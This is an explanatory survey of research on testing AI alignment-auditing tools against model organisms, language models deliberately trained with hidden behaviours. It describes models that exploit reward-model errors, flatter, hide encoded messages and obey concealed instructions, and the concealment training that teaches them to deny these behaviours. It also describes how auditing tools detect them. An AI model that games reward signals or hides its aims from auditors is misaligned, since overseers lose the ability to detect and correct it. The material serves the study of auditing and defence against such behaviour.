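# Testing AI auditing tools on hidden behaviours planted by unseen training methods

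## Planted behaviours, the methods that plant them, and the tools that look for them

Alignment auditing is the search for hidden or unintended behaviour in an AI system. Auditors of large language models have many tools, from prompting tricks to methods that read the numbers inside the network while it runs. To test a tool, researchers usually check whether it leads an auditor to the behaviour planted in a model organism, which is a language model deliberately trained to act in a known odd or harmful way. The planted behaviour might be flattery, a quiet loyalty to one country, or a habit of mentioning submarines whenever military matters come up.

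A pass is harder to interpret. If a tool leads auditors to the planted behaviour in every model of its test set, it may have detected the behaviour itself, or it may have detected traces left by the training method that planted it. The score would be the same in either case, but a model that acquired the behaviour another way would not carry those traces. One remedy is to test the tool on models trained to have the behaviour by a method that was not used in developing the tool.

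### Why an audit needs a known answer

An auditor who examines an ordinary commercial model has no known answer to check a tool's results against. If the tool finds nothing, the model may be clean or the tool may be weak, and if it points to a hidden aim, nobody can confirm it. Samuel Marks and colleagues at the AI developer Anthropic avoided this problem by building a model with an objective that they knew and the auditors did not. *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025) describes the blind auditing game that followed.

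The objective concerned reward models, which are AIs that score a chatbot's answers during training, in imitation of human judges. The chatbot learns to give answers that score well. The team invented 52 errors that reward models supposedly make, such as giving high marks to any recipe that contains chocolate. They trained Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku on machine-written documents that presented these errors as fact, then trained it to exploit 47 of them and held back the other five as a check. The finished model also exploited errors it had not been trained to exploit, which suggested that it had a general aim of pleasing reward models and not just 47 separate habits. The model freely admitted this aim by default, so the team also trained it never to do so.

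Four teams who knew none of this then investigated the model, three of them with a sample of its training data. After this open-ended investigation, the organisers showed each team one of the odd behaviours and asked for its root cause and a list of other behaviours with the same cause. Only the team without training data got it wrong.

One researcher on the best-performing team found the training data about reward-model errors in 90 minutes. The team used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into features that people can interpret. They gave the model a sentence about an AI with potentially concerning behaviours and browsed the active features until they found one tied to reward-model errors. The researchers later used the same sentence to query the training documents with a semantic search, which ranks texts by similarity of meaning, and it found the incriminating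 documents equally well. The behaviour had been planted using texts that openly discuss misbehaving AI, so a query on that subject was enough to find them. The autoencoder may therefore not have extracted knowledge that the model's answers didn't reveal, as it first seemed to have done.

Anthropic still saw some value in the sparse autoencoder. When researchers started from the model's recipe for a chocolate omelette, semantic search returned only more recipes, while the autoencoder still showed features about reward-model errors. But the episode shows that a tool can easily succeed partly because of how the behaviour was planted. One of the researchers gave another example in the online discussion of *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Given an empty prompt, the model produced text that revealed the reward-model errors in 2.4 per cent of samples. The researcher called this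 "purely an artifact of our model's training" and estimated that the rate would be about zero if developers had mixed the documents into the model's original training.

A later copy of the model gives weaker evidence for the same conclusion. In *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, an openly available model, using the same documents but a different training procedure afterwards. Two prompting tools that make the model write in a voice other than the assistant's revealed the secret in 1.2 and 11.4 per cent of samples from the original, but in almost none from the copy. Both the underlying model and the training had changed, so this comparison cannot show which change caused the drop.

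### Ways of planting a behaviour

An implant method is the whole procedure used to plant a behaviour in a model. It includes the kind of data, how the researchers generated it, the training objective, and the stage of training at which the behaviour is planted. Most methods use fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest form, the model learns to reproduce a set of target texts.

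Transcript distillation is SFT on conversations in which the assistant shows the behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) used it in *AuditBench*, a collection of 56 model organisms with 14 different behaviours. They instructed a version of Claude Sonnet to play PRISM-4, a fictitious model with the target behaviour. Another model came up with 3,000 situations, some that should bring out the behaviour and some borderline ones that should not, and held short conversations with PRISM-4. The researchers added 3,000 everyday conversations so that the trained model would behave normally on most inputs, then fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B Instruct on all 6,000, computing the loss only on the assistant's messages.

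Synthetic document fine-tuning trains a model on descriptions of a behaviour instead of demonstrations. For the same benchmark, one language model wrote a story in which researchers discover the behaviour in a model called PRISM-4, and listed about ten key facts. A second model turned the story and facts into 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations. Sheshadri and colleagues found that a model trained on these documents alone behaves as they say PRISM-4 behaves, once a prompt tells it that it is PRISM-4.

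Preference training needs pairs of answers to the same prompt, one chosen and one rejected. The usual form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which raises the likelihood of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg and colleagues, 2026) planted eight false beliefs about cake baking, such as an oven temperature of 450°F where 350°F would be right, using pairs of answers that differed only in the false fact. The researchers who built the copy of the auditing-game model sampled several answers to each prompt, scored them by how many reward-model errors they exploited, and paired the two highest-scoring answers with the two lowest-scoring. They also tried plain SFT on the high-scoring answers, but the resulting model's aim generalised less well to the held-back errors than the DPO model's did, so the choice of method can affect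 how general the learned behaviour is.

Researchers normally apply these methods post hoc, after the model's ordinary training is complete. Integrated training instead mixes the planting data into the ordinary training. This requires access to that training, and Szablewski and colleagues had it because the whole pipeline of OLMo 2, a family of open models, is public. Their steps were:

1. Take the one-billion-parameter model as it stood just before its own DPO stage.
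2. Change or add a small share of the preference data for that stage, always under 2.5 per cent of a set of 378,301 pairs, so that this share carries the behaviour. To plant a preference for Italian food, for instance, they had a language model rewrite chosen answers to questions about food.
3. Run the DPO stage again on the altered data.

The result approximates a model whose ordinary training data happened to favour the behaviour. This training differs greatly from the post-hoc runs on the same model, which used 224 to 13,504 examples. In the narrowest of those runs, every example concerned the planted behaviour.

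There are variations on all of these recipes. Researchers can mix unrelated text into the planting data to make the training less narrow. They can also use knowledge distillation, in which a fresh "student" model learns from the transcripts of a "teacher" that already has the behaviour. Szablewski and colleagues took teacher and student from different model families. Wang, Bau and Wallace (2026), in *How to train your model organism*, propose a step at the end of the process, in which they blend the planted model back towards its parent:

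W = (1 − q) · W_parent + q · W_planted

Here W denotes the weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Setting q = 1 leaves the planted model unchanged, and q = 0 gives the parent model, which has no planted behaviour. Values in between make the model more natural but remove some of the behaviour.

### Adapters and concealment

Many model organisms differ from their parent only by a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. To make one, researchers freeze the parent's weights and train a pair of narrow matrices, whose product they add to the frozen weights. The rank is the width of those matrices and limits how complicated the change can be. The AuditBench adapters have rank 64 and the copied auditing-game model's adapter has rank 256, whereas Szablewski and colleagues used no adapters and trained every weight. Adapters are convenient because they are small and researchers can add several together,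 one for each stage of training.

A model organism that admits its behaviour to anyone who asks makes a poor test. Concealment training, which AuditBench calls adversarial training, is meant to prevent this. Sheshadri and colleagues had one model interrogate another, which was playing PRISM-4, until it confessed. A third model rewrote each confession into an answer that did not reveal the behaviour. There were two versions of the remaining steps.

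In the SFT form, the model organism learns to reproduce the rewritten answers. The other form uses Kahneman-Tversky optimisation (KTO), which trains on good and bad examples that need not come in pairs. The rewritten answers are the good examples and the original confessions are the bad ones, so KTO penalises confession directly, which SFT does not. Both forms include conversations that show the planted behaviour, because the model might otherwise lose the behaviour while learning to hide it. The researchers trained the concealment as a second adapter, with the first one frozen, and summed the two. DPO can also train concealment. The copied auditing-game model learned it from pairs in which one answer revealed the objective and the other did not.

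### The tools

Black-box tools require access only to the model's inputs and outputs. The simplest is prompting, in which the auditor chats with the model, sets its instructions and follows up on anything strange. In prefilling, the auditor writes the first words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. During the auditing game, a prefill styled as a private scratchpad sometimes led the model to write that it should avoid mentioning reward models. User persona sampling makes the model write the user's next message, and text completion has it continue a text without the chat format. Some tools come with a scaffold, here an auxiliary model that writes a large batch of varied prompts so that the auditor does not have to write them.

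White-box tools read or change activations, the numbers that a network computes at each layer for each piece of text.

- Sparse autoencoders break activations into features, each of which tends to respond to some recognisable topic or pattern.
- The logit lens applies the model's last step, which turns activations into word predictions, to an earlier layer. It shows which words the activations at that layer already favour. The Jacobian lens is a refinement that works better in early layers.
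- Activation oracles are language models that researchers have trained to answer plain-language questions about another model's activations.
- Steering adds a fixed set of numbers to the activations while the model writes, for example the difference between its activations on an honest and on a dishonest answer. The auditor then compares the altered output with the normal one.

Model diffing compares a model with the version it was trained from to find what changed. It combines well with the other white-box tools, since auditors can apply a logit lens or an oracle to the difference between two sets of activations as well as to a single set. Auditing is easier with a reference version, but Szablewski and colleagues point out that many frontier models have no natural one.

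Some tools are trained on model organisms. In *Introspection Adapters*, Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned several hundred models with known behaviours and then trained a single LoRA adapter across all of them. An auditor attaches the adapter to a new model fine-tuned from the same parent and asks the model whether it has any unusual characteristics. If the adapter works, the model's answer describes the planted behaviour.

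An investigator agent is a language model that conducts the audit on its own with one or more of these tools. The agent in AuditBench runs on Claude Haiku 4.5. It questions the target model until it has written 25,000 tokens (word fragments), then submits ten guesses about the hidden behaviour. A classifier checks whether any of the ten matches the true answer. Sheshadri and colleagues repeated this 16 times for each combination of target and tool. Human teams could not repeat an audit this way, because they cannot start afresh once they know the answer. Since only one of the ten guesses has to be right, a high success rate does not mean that the agent was sure of its answer.

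### What a test can hold out

Developers rarely test a tool on exactly the models that they used to build it. They hold something back, and it matters what. A little notation helps here. In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026), a fine-tuned model has the weights

θᵢ = θ₀ + τᵢ

where θ₀ stands for the parent model and τᵢ for the change that fine-tuning made. An introspection tool learns from some of these changes and then faces a new one, τ_test. The formula leaves open where the new change comes from. One can extend it by writing τ(b, m) for the change that results when method m plants behaviour b.

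Holding out individual models guarantees only that τ_test is new. The behaviour b and the method m may both have appeared before, as when researchers plant the same behaviour again from a fresh batch of transcripts. A tool that has memorised particular models will fail such a test, but one that has learned to recognise a particular behaviour or method will pass.

Holding out behaviours tests a tool on new behaviours, but not on new methods of planting them. The development of the AuditBench tools came close to this. Sheshadri and colleagues tuned the tools on twelve models, which covered six of the fourteen behaviours and both methods of planting them (transcripts and documents). These models used only the SFT form of concealment, so the tuning left out KTO concealment as well as the other eight behaviours.

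Holding out implant methods makes the method m new. Ideally the behaviour b stays the same, so that a drop in the tool's success has only one candidate cause. Existing tests seldom change the method alone. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on unseen behaviours from the categories in its training set, and also on models built by other researchers, including AuditBench and the copied auditing-game model. These outside models differ from the training set in both behaviour and training method, so if the adapter fails on one of them, either difference could be the cause. A success is more informative, but even then the method is not always entirely new. For most categories, Shenoy and colleagues made their training data by instructing the parent model to act out the behaviour, which closely resembles the transcript distillation used for half of AuditBench.

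The case for holding out implant methods as well as models and behaviours depends on four premises, any one of which could be false even if the others are true. For example, planting might leave marks that no tool uses, or scores might vary between methods only because some methods plant the behaviour more strongly.

1. Implant methods leave marks in a model besides the behaviour that they plant. A mark of this kind is an implant signature if it would be absent had the same behaviour arisen another way.
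2. A tool's score depends on the implant method, even when the behaviour is the same and the models show it equally often in situations meant to elicit it.
3. When developers train, tune or select a tool on models from one implant method, the tool becomes fitted to that method, and part of its score comes from the method's signature.
4. A test on models from a held-out implant method exposes the fitting, because the familiar signature is missing. The resulting fall in the tool's success is the transfer gap.

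## What a training method leaves in a model besides the intended behaviour

There is plenty of evidence that fine-tuning leaves traces in a model. The first premise, that these traces come from the implant method, is harder to show because that requires a comparison with models trained in a different way.

Marks also differ in how an auditor can use them. Some are alteration marks, which show that someone has changed the model but not for what purpose. For example, almost any careless training could cause a model's reasoning to break off into stray words. Others are content leaks, which show what the planting data were about, as when a model brings up an obscure drug in response to a request for career advice. Either kind could help an auditor who only has to sort altered models from unaltered ones, but an alteration mark is almost no help to an investigator agent, which has to name the behaviour.

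### Reading the subject of training from unrelated text

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, found content leaks in the activations of fine-tuned models even when the models were processing unrelated text. They compared each model with its parent in five steps:

1. Run both models on 10,000 samples of ordinary text, and record the activations at the middle layer for the first five tokens of each sample.
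2. Subtract the parent's activations from the fine-tuned model's at each position j, which gives δⱼ = hⱼ(tuned) − hⱼ(parent).
3. Average δⱼ over all the samples. Differences peculiar to one sample largely cancel out. What remains, here called mⱼ, is a constant shift that the fine-tuning added whatever the text.
4. Turn mⱼ into words. The logit lens is one way to do this. Another is Patchscope, which inserts a scaled copy of mⱼ at the end of a prompt whose pattern is to repeat each token. The model then tends to produce the tokens that the inserted numbers most resemble.
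5. Steer the fine-tuned model by adding a multiple of mⱼ to its activations while it answers 20 everyday requests. The multiple is the largest that still leaves the answers coherent.

The average difference on unrelated text carried information about the subject a model was fine-tuned on, so fine-tuning had changed more than how the model handles that subject. At the best of the five positions, between 20 and 80 per cent of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the subject. The steered answers also resembled the fine-tuning data. One organism had acquired a love of cats from training only on number sequences. Its top ten tokens included "cat", "tiger" and "kitty", and when the researchers steered it and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it offered a cosy cat coffee.

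The test covered 33 organisms based on seven models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Twenty learned false facts from synthetic documents. Six trained on one narrow kind of harmful advice, such as risky investment tips, and became misaligned more broadly. Another six played a guessing game in which they had to hide a word, and the last was the cat-loving model.

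A person who already knows the answer can easily see it in a list of tokens, so Minder and colleagues gave the evidence to a GPT-5 agent that did not know it. The agent received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and could then send a few prompts to the organism and its parent. A second model graded the agent's description of the fine-tuning from 1 to 5. The black-box agents received ordinary answers to the same 20 requests instead of the tokens and steered answers.

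| Agent | Prompts allowed | Organisms with grade 2 or better | Organisms with grade 4 or better |
|---|---|---|---|
| With activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Black-box | 50 | 39% | 1% |

For a false-fact organism, a grade of 2 required only the core topic, such as cake baking, while higher grades required particular claims, such as the wrong oven temperature. So the leak usually revealed the subject of the training and much less often the details. Knowing the subject still helps an auditor a great deal, because it shows what to ask about. The black-box agents did well only on the guessing-game organisms, which openly reveal the game they were trained to play.

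### Why narrow training leaks

Minder and colleagues suspect overfitting. If every training example concerns baking, a model can improve its predictions by representing baking all the time, and nothing in the data penalises it for doing so. To test this, they removed the constant shift and measured how well the model then predicted text. At each position they replaced the activation with

h′ = P·h(parent) + (I − P)·h(tuned)

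where P projects onto the direction of the average difference m, and I is the identity matrix. The model thus kept everything that it had learned except in this one direction, where it went back to its parent's values.

The researchers did this with three small models and averaged the results over three false facts. All three models became worse at predicting their fine-tuning data, so the shift had helped with that. Two of them became better at predicting ordinary text, as one would expect if the shift were overfitting. The third, Gemma 3 1B, became slightly worse, but no more so than when the researchers replaced its activations along unrelated directions.

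If uniform data cause the leak, more varied data should reduce it. Minder and colleagues kept the 40,000 planting documents and added up to 80,000 samples of web text. Adding just one sample for every ten documents weakened the leak considerably, and with equal amounts of both, no agent averaged a grade above 2. But the planted belief also became weaker, most of all in Llama 3.2 1B. They advise mixing in as much unrelated data as possible while making sure the model still learns the behaviour, though in later experiments mixing did not reliably help.

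### Leaks that appear in conversation

Auditors can find some traces of training just by questioning the model, without access to the network itself. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) used synthetic documents to plant false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, and studied how firmly the models believed them. They found that an auditor could often learn the planted fact by asking the model whether it had any surprising or unconventional beliefs.

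The wording of the documents probably explains this. The language model that wrote them used words of surprise far more often than ordinary web text does, presumably because it detected that the facts were odd. The fine-tuned model therefore learned both the fact and an association between the fact and surprise. A model that had learned the same mistake from cookbooks stating it as routine would not have this association. The question is therefore a clear example of a trick that depends on an implant signature. Slocum and colleagues advise researchers to check that their document writer does not present the facts as unexpected.

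Their models also mentioned planted facts without being asked. One had been taught that Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, did very well in trials and won unanimous approval. It mentioned Relyvrio when asked what to consider in choosing a career in healthcare policy. When the researchers told models that they had recently learned something false and asked what it was, some named the planted fact. They named it about as often when asked about something true they had learned, so they were naming it because it was prominent, not because they recognised it as false.

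Slocum and colleagues reduced how often the model brought up the planted fact by adding an equal amount of web text to the training data and starting every document with a fixed tag that did not count towards the training loss. The model could then learn to bring up the fact after the tag, which never occurs in a real conversation. The trained models still mentioned the subject somewhat more than their parent did, and the researchers warned that this could make auditing games artificially easy.

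The documents used to train AuditBench's model organisms, which describe the invented model PRISM-4, leaked in the same way. Arcadia Alignment's *Your Model Organisms Might Be Fried* (2026), an informal note on a few weeks of exploratory work, examined the organisms built on a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model. Although no prompt mentioned PRISM-4, 15.2 per cent of 18,584 completions referred to it or to Nexus, its fictional maker. The team judged 41 per cent of a sample of 300 leaks to be complete non-sequiturs. About half of those also described the hidden behaviour as established fact, so roughly three in every hundred completions revealed it when nothing in the prompt called for it. When asked what had inspired the author of an unnamed book, the organism trained to flatter answered that it was PRISM-4 and its habit of offering personalised praise.

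An investigator agent that collects a few hundred completions would probably find several such statements. Independent researchers replied to the note that they had found similar leakage in many other public organisms and had built a tool that ranks completions so that the leaks appear first. They warned that future deceptive models would contain no such leaks. The 15.2 per cent figure is also limited because it comes from the Qwen organisms, and one of AuditBench's developers replied that the benchmark's core results all came from the Llama ones.

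### Damage, and a dispute about it

Arcadia Alignment focused mainly on harm to the rest of the model. It tested three collections of model organisms: AuditBench, a set with strong personalities such as "poetic" or "loving", and a set trained on narrowly harmful data. It measured general knowledge, instruction-following, needless refusals, the ability to predict web text, and preference coherence, a score between 0 and 1 for how consistently a model chooses between outcomes.

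Most model organisms kept their general knowledge, which developers are most likely to check. But they followed instructions less well and predicted web text less accurately than their parent models, and almost all had much less coherent preferences. No organism stayed close to its parent on every measure. In the AuditBench organism that defers to users, the share of answers with a properly formed reasoning section fell from 100 to 56 per cent. Some of its reasoning consisted of stray fragments in Russian and Chinese.

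Commenters objected to much of this. The AuditBench developer explained that the team had deliberately trained its organisms without reasoning, because a model that reasons at length is harder to keep from revealing its hidden behaviour. For Qwen, the team had written a conversation format with no reasoning section, which probably caused the broken reasoning. If so, the breakage is still a side effect of the implant method, but a trivial one that a different format would have avoided.

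Another commenter argued that most of the supposed damage was part of the intended behaviour. A model trained to be poetic or humorous will probably follow precise instructions less closely, and one pushed hard towards goodness will probably refuse a little more often. Predicting web text is also a poor test of a model tuned for conversation. The commenter accepted that the loss of preference coherence might be real, but thought it fairer to say that the planted quirks are more prominent than they should be in a test of auditing.

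The second objection affects what counts as an implant signature. If a humorous model follows instructions badly because it is always joking, a model that became humorous in some other way would do the same, so the defect comes from the behaviour and not from the training method. To tell which of the two causes a defect, a researcher has to plant the same behaviour by two methods and see whether the defect appears with both. Arcadia Alignment compared each organism only with its parent, which can't separate the two causes.

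### Behaviour that does not last

A planted behaviour can also be easy to erase. Researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B to obey encoded instructions hidden in a user's message and to deny doing so. It obeyed 81 per cent of these instructions, but only 8 per cent after further training on 500 examples from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions and answers. Another model had learned never to write the word "smile". After training on 4,000 Alpaca examples, it wrote the word in answer to 175 of 200 prompts designed to elicit it.

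This matters for any auditing tool that trains the model it examines. The same researchers fine-tuned the first organism to admit its mistakes, a technique others had proposed for making models confess hidden aims. The training mostly removed the hidden behaviour and taught the organism to confess even when it had nothing to confess. Confessions rose from under 1 per cent to 59 per cent, but the organism afterwards obeyed only 8 per cent of the hidden instructions, so most of the confessions were false. It also confessed on 28 per cent of the prompts that contained no hidden instruction.

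Organisms trained on synthetic documents did not retain their behaviours much better. The flattering organism from AuditBench flattered in 22 of 25 answers before the honesty training and in none afterwards. The effect was somewhat more persistent in a model trained on a false Olympic result, whose rate of agreement with the claim fell from 77 to 29 per cent after Alpaca training.

An auditor can learn little about what the behaviour is from this kind of fragility, so it is an alteration mark. It may or may not also be an implant signature, since the experiments did not include any behaviour that a model had acquired in its ordinary training. The further training was also less mild than the number of examples suggests. Alpaca's answers are probably quite unlike those a modern Llama model would write, and learning to imitate them may have required large changes to the model.

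### Measuring the distance from the parent

Wang and colleagues turned these scattered observations into a set of criteria. Besides showing its planted behaviour, they argue, a good model organism should remain as capable as its parent and should produce natural outputs. They measure each of these separately:

- **Behaviour.** How often the organism shows the behaviour when the trigger is present, and how often it does so after the researchers have removed the trigger.
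- **Capability.** Its score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and on MT-Bench, in which a language model marks answers in ordinary chats. For specialised organisms there is also a test of the subject in question.
- **Natural reasoning.** How well a judge can tell the organism's worked solutions to school mathematics problems from its parent's, after seeing a few examples of each. An accuracy of 50 per cent is no better than guessing, and means that the two are indistinguishable.
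- **Natural activations.** The share of tokens that relate to the planted subject when Patchscope decodes the average activation difference, as in the work of Minder and colleagues.

Only the activation measure detects content leaks, while the capability and natural reasoning measures detect alteration. The results show that an organism can have one kind of mark without the other. Wang and colleagues applied their criteria to organisms from Szablewski and colleagues and to Pando, a set of organisms built on Gemma 2 2B that follow a hidden rule when asked whether to buy a particular car. The table gives their figures for some of these organisms.

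| Model | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench | Judge's accuracy on reasoning (%) | Decoded tokens on the planted subject (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B (parent) | 57.6 | 7.5 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Car-buying rule, the most complex version, SFT | 54.6 | 5.9 | 76.0 | 0.7 |
| OLMo 2 1B (parent) | 38.6 | 5.34 | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| False cake facts, transcripts plus unrelated data | 37.2 | 3.85 | 57.7 | 0.0 |
| False cake facts, synthetic documents | 38.6 | 5.24 | 49.8 | 22.5 |

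The car-buying organisms are worse at chat than their parent and reason in a recognisably different way, yet their activations reveal almost nothing about cars. By contrast, the organism that learned about cakes from documents performs almost exactly like its parent on every ordinary test, but more than a fifth of the decoded tokens are about baking. A developer who checked only for damage would accept it, but an auditor with access to activations could find out about it much more easily than about the other cake organism.

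Comparing the two cake organisms with each other also isolates the effect of the training method, which comparing them with the parent cannot do. Their planted facts are the same but their marks differ, so the difference must come from the method. The car-buying organisms show the same effect. Wang and colleagues retrained them with DPO to follow the same rules just as accurately, and the judge's accuracy on their reasoning fell from about 77 per cent to between 53 and 58 per cent.

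Narrow training does not always leave clear traces of its subject. Wang and colleagues built model organisms with biases in medical decisions, such as a tendency to choose aggressive treatment for young patients. They trained the models only to pick an answer from a list. All the training questions were medical, but on average about 1 per cent or less of the decoded tokens were related to the bias. This is plausibly because the loss covered only the chosen answer, so representing the subject everywhere would not have reduced the loss.

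Mixing unrelated data into training can leave a mark. When Wang and colleagues added general chat data to the training of the medical organisms, the judge recognised their reasoning more easily in all six comparisons. The organisms had copied the style of the chat data. With one chat dataset, 11.1 per cent of their mathematics solutions used bullet points, compared with 1.5 per cent of the parent's. With another, their solutions had half as many lines as the parent's. The mixing was meant to remove content leaks but added an alteration mark, so Wang and colleagues advise against it unless there is another reason to mix.

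### When damage makes a model harder to read

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that less damaged organisms are easier to audit, though one might expect the opposite. They ran the logit lens on the raw activations of 19 organisms by Szablewski and colleagues and measured how much probability fell on words connected with the planted behaviour. This probability tended to be higher in organisms that were closer to their parent. Its rank correlation was +0.76 with MMLU, +0.61 with MT-Bench and +0.58 with natural reasoning.

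The finding rests on only nineteen organisms, and the correlations nearly disappear when the logit lens is applied to activation differences instead of raw activations. The correlations also mainly reflect one contrast between training objectives. Organisms trained with DPO kept more of their capability and gave clearer readouts than those trained with SFT. Something else about DPO may therefore have made the behaviour easier to read, with the preserved capability only a side effect. Wang and colleagues claim only a correlation.

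The car-buying organisms allow a better comparison, since each rule exists in an SFT and a DPO version. Retraining that restored more of a model's capability also tended to make an agent better at working out the rule from the logit lens. For one of the more complicated rules, the agent's accuracy in predicting the model's decisions rose from 56 to 76 per cent. Of the nine tools tested, only the logit lens had a robust relationship of this kind.

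Comparing the versions of each rule controls for the rule's simplicity, which matters because a simple rule is easier to guess and planting it does less harm to the model. Among the original 80 organisms, nearly every tool worked better on the more capable models. But so did an agent that had no access to the model and saw only ten of its decisions, which the model's chat ability could not have affected. Once Wang and colleagues allowed for how simple each rule was, the relationship vanished.

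In the medical model organisms, the relationship between retained ability and how much the Jacobian lens revealed varied with the bias. The lens revealed more about race-biased organisms that had kept more of their medical knowledge (correlation +0.49), but less about gender-biased organisms that had kept more of their chat ability (correlation −0.40). So damage was not consistently associated with easier or harder audits.

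Damage to a model could also hinder an auditor. The original car-buying organisms had learned to give one-word answers and could not explain them when an auditor asked. A less damaged model might have given a reason that hinted at the rule. An implant method can therefore make a tool look better than it is, through leaks, or worse than it is, by damaging the abilities the tool relies on.

### Whether real misalignment would leave traces too

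One objection to the premise is that a hidden aim in a commercial model would also have come from training, which would have left traces. On this view, a tool that detects those traces is doing what an auditor would want, rather than exploiting an artefact.

The reply depends on how strong the traces would be and what they would contain. Minder and colleagues applied their method to models that had been through broad chat training and found few traces or none. Models adapted to a specialised field, which is less narrow training than most organisms receive, showed weaker traces that were still partly detectable. The researchers also compared ten false-fact organisms with the pretrained models from before chat training, so that the difference included all of the chat training as well as the planting. The agent identified the planted subject about as well as before, so a short run of training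 on narrow documents had left a stronger trace than all of the chat training.

Szablewski and colleagues made organisms by integrated training, and these are the closest thing to a model that acquired a quirk by accident. When Wang and colleagues decoded the activation differences of these organisms, at most 0.5 per cent of the tokens concerned the planted behaviour. This too shows that the leak does not have to accompany the behaviour. But fine-tuning with DPO after the ordinary training, on the cake facts or the submarines, also left hardly any leak, so the kind of data and the training objective seem to matter at least as much as the stage of training.

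Even synthetic documents do not always leave a trace that a tool can use. Slocum and colleagues trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's activations, to separate planted falsehoods from true statements. The probes detected most of the falsehoods but missed the most plausible ones, including every invented event set after the model's original training data ended. The researchers had also planted true facts in the same way, so that the probes could not succeed just by detecting synthetic text. When they left these facts out, the probes detected more of the falsehoods, which suggests that the synthetic training itself had left a trace. Such a probe can only assess a statement that the auditor already has, so it would not help an investigator agent think of the hidden behaviour.

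The objection holds where the threat itself involves narrow training. A company might fine-tune a model on a small, specialised dataset containing bad advice, or an attacker might plant a behaviour the same way researchers do. The organisms trained on narrowly harmful data resemble the first case. The agent reliably recognised bad training data or odd behaviour in three of the six from the activation differences alone. The real model would contain similar traces, but an auditor would need the version from before the fine-tuning to find them this way. The evidence gives little reason to expect traces nearly as strong from a behaviour that developed slowly during broad training.

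## How much audit results change with the implant method

Marks left by training matter to a test of auditing tools only if they change the results, so the second premise is that a tool's score depends on the implant method, even when the planted behaviour is the same and the models show it equally often. Two collections of model organisms can be used to check this premise. AuditBench covers many behaviours in a large model, but its developers did not make each behaviour equally strong under every method. Szablewski and colleagues matched the strength of each behaviour across methods, but only for three harmless behaviours in models with about one billion parameters.

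### AuditBench's four training configurations

Sheshadri and colleagues planted each of their 14 behaviours in four ways, using either transcripts or synthetic documents, combined with either SFT or KTO concealment training. This gave them 56 models. Some of the behaviours, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others need a particular setting. For example, one model hides encoded messages about AI welfare in its output, but only when the task appears to be generating synthetic data.

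The investigator agent audited every model in 13 tool configurations. In one of them it could only chat with the model, and each of the other twelve added a single tool:

- prefilling, user persona sampling or text completion, each with and without a scaffold that writes the prompts
- sparse autoencoders, the logit lens or activation oracles
- steering towards honesty, or towards the answers that a revealing prefill produces
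- summaries of test conversations that Petri, a separate auditing agent, had already held with the model.

With 16 runs for each model and configuration, there were 11,648 audits in total. An audit counted as a success if any of the agent's ten guesses was right.

The agent's success rate varied greatly with how the model was trained. Averaged over the tools, the agent found the behaviour in 51.3 per cent of audits when the model had learned it from documents and been trained to conceal it with SFT, but in only 22.2 per cent when the model had learned it from transcripts and been trained to conceal it with KTO. Both groups contain the same 14 behaviours, so the gap cannot be due to one group having easier behaviours to find.

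The contrast was sharper for scaffolded text completion, the most successful tool overall. Its success rate was 86.6 per cent on document-trained models with SFT concealment and 82.6 per cent on those with KTO concealment. It averaged 58.0 per cent over all 56 models. Since the four configurations contain equal numbers of audits, it must have averaged about 31 per cent on the transcript-trained models. Testing this tool only on document-trained models would therefore give a success rate more than twice as high as testing it only on transcript-trained models.

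This may be because synthetic document fine-tuning trains the model to continue plain text about PRISM-4 and its behaviour, and text completion prompts the model in the same format. Transcript distillation never trains the model on such documents, so the tool may have less to elicit.

Willingness to confess does not explain so well why document-trained models were easier to audit. According to Sheshadri and colleagues' March 2026 announcement, document-trained models confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts before any concealment training, and transcript-trained models on about 9 per cent. Concealment training with KTO reduced these rates to about 2 and 1 per cent. If confession were the only reason for the difference in auditing, KTO should have removed most of it. Yet scaffolded text completion still succeeded on more than four in five of the document-trained models after KTO. Concealment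 training had taught the models what to say as an assistant, and text completion does not prompt them in that role.

Some tools worked with both planting methods, at least for particular behaviours. In one AuditBench behaviour, the model gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally. Using scaffolded user persona sampling on models with SFT concealment, the agent found this behaviour in 15 of 16 runs on the document-trained model and 14 of 16 on the transcript-trained one. When made to write a user's message, the models produced users who claimed to work at Anthropic, and the agent then compared how the models treated staff of different companies. Results can therefore differ greatly between planting methods on average but not for some pairs of tool and behaviour.

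### A data error and the revised figures

The figures above come from the revised AuditBench paper, and some differ from those in the March announcement. The agent with chat alone had a success rate of about 37 per cent in the announcement and 35.5 per cent in the revised paper. The announcement reported success rates above 50 per cent for two tools, scaffolded text completion and scaffolded user persona sampling. In the revised results, scaffolded prefilling also exceeds 50 per cent.

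Between the two versions, Sheshadri and colleagues found an error in their KTO training data. On average, 11.2 per cent of the training pairs had a user's message where the assistant's answer should have been. The error occurred only among the good examples, so KTO rewarded the models for writing the user's part. The affected models would finish an answer and then invent a reply from the user. A scan of 11,060 audit transcripts found this in 2,240, all but five of them from KTO models.

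The team corrected the data, retrained the affected models and repeated every experiment. In a test on the worst-affected model, the share of responses flagged for invented user messages fell from 66.3 to 0.6 per cent, and the remaining flags were false alarms. The error may not explain all the changes in the figures, because the announcement also describes a somewhat different agent, which kept a research log and a running list of hypotheses.

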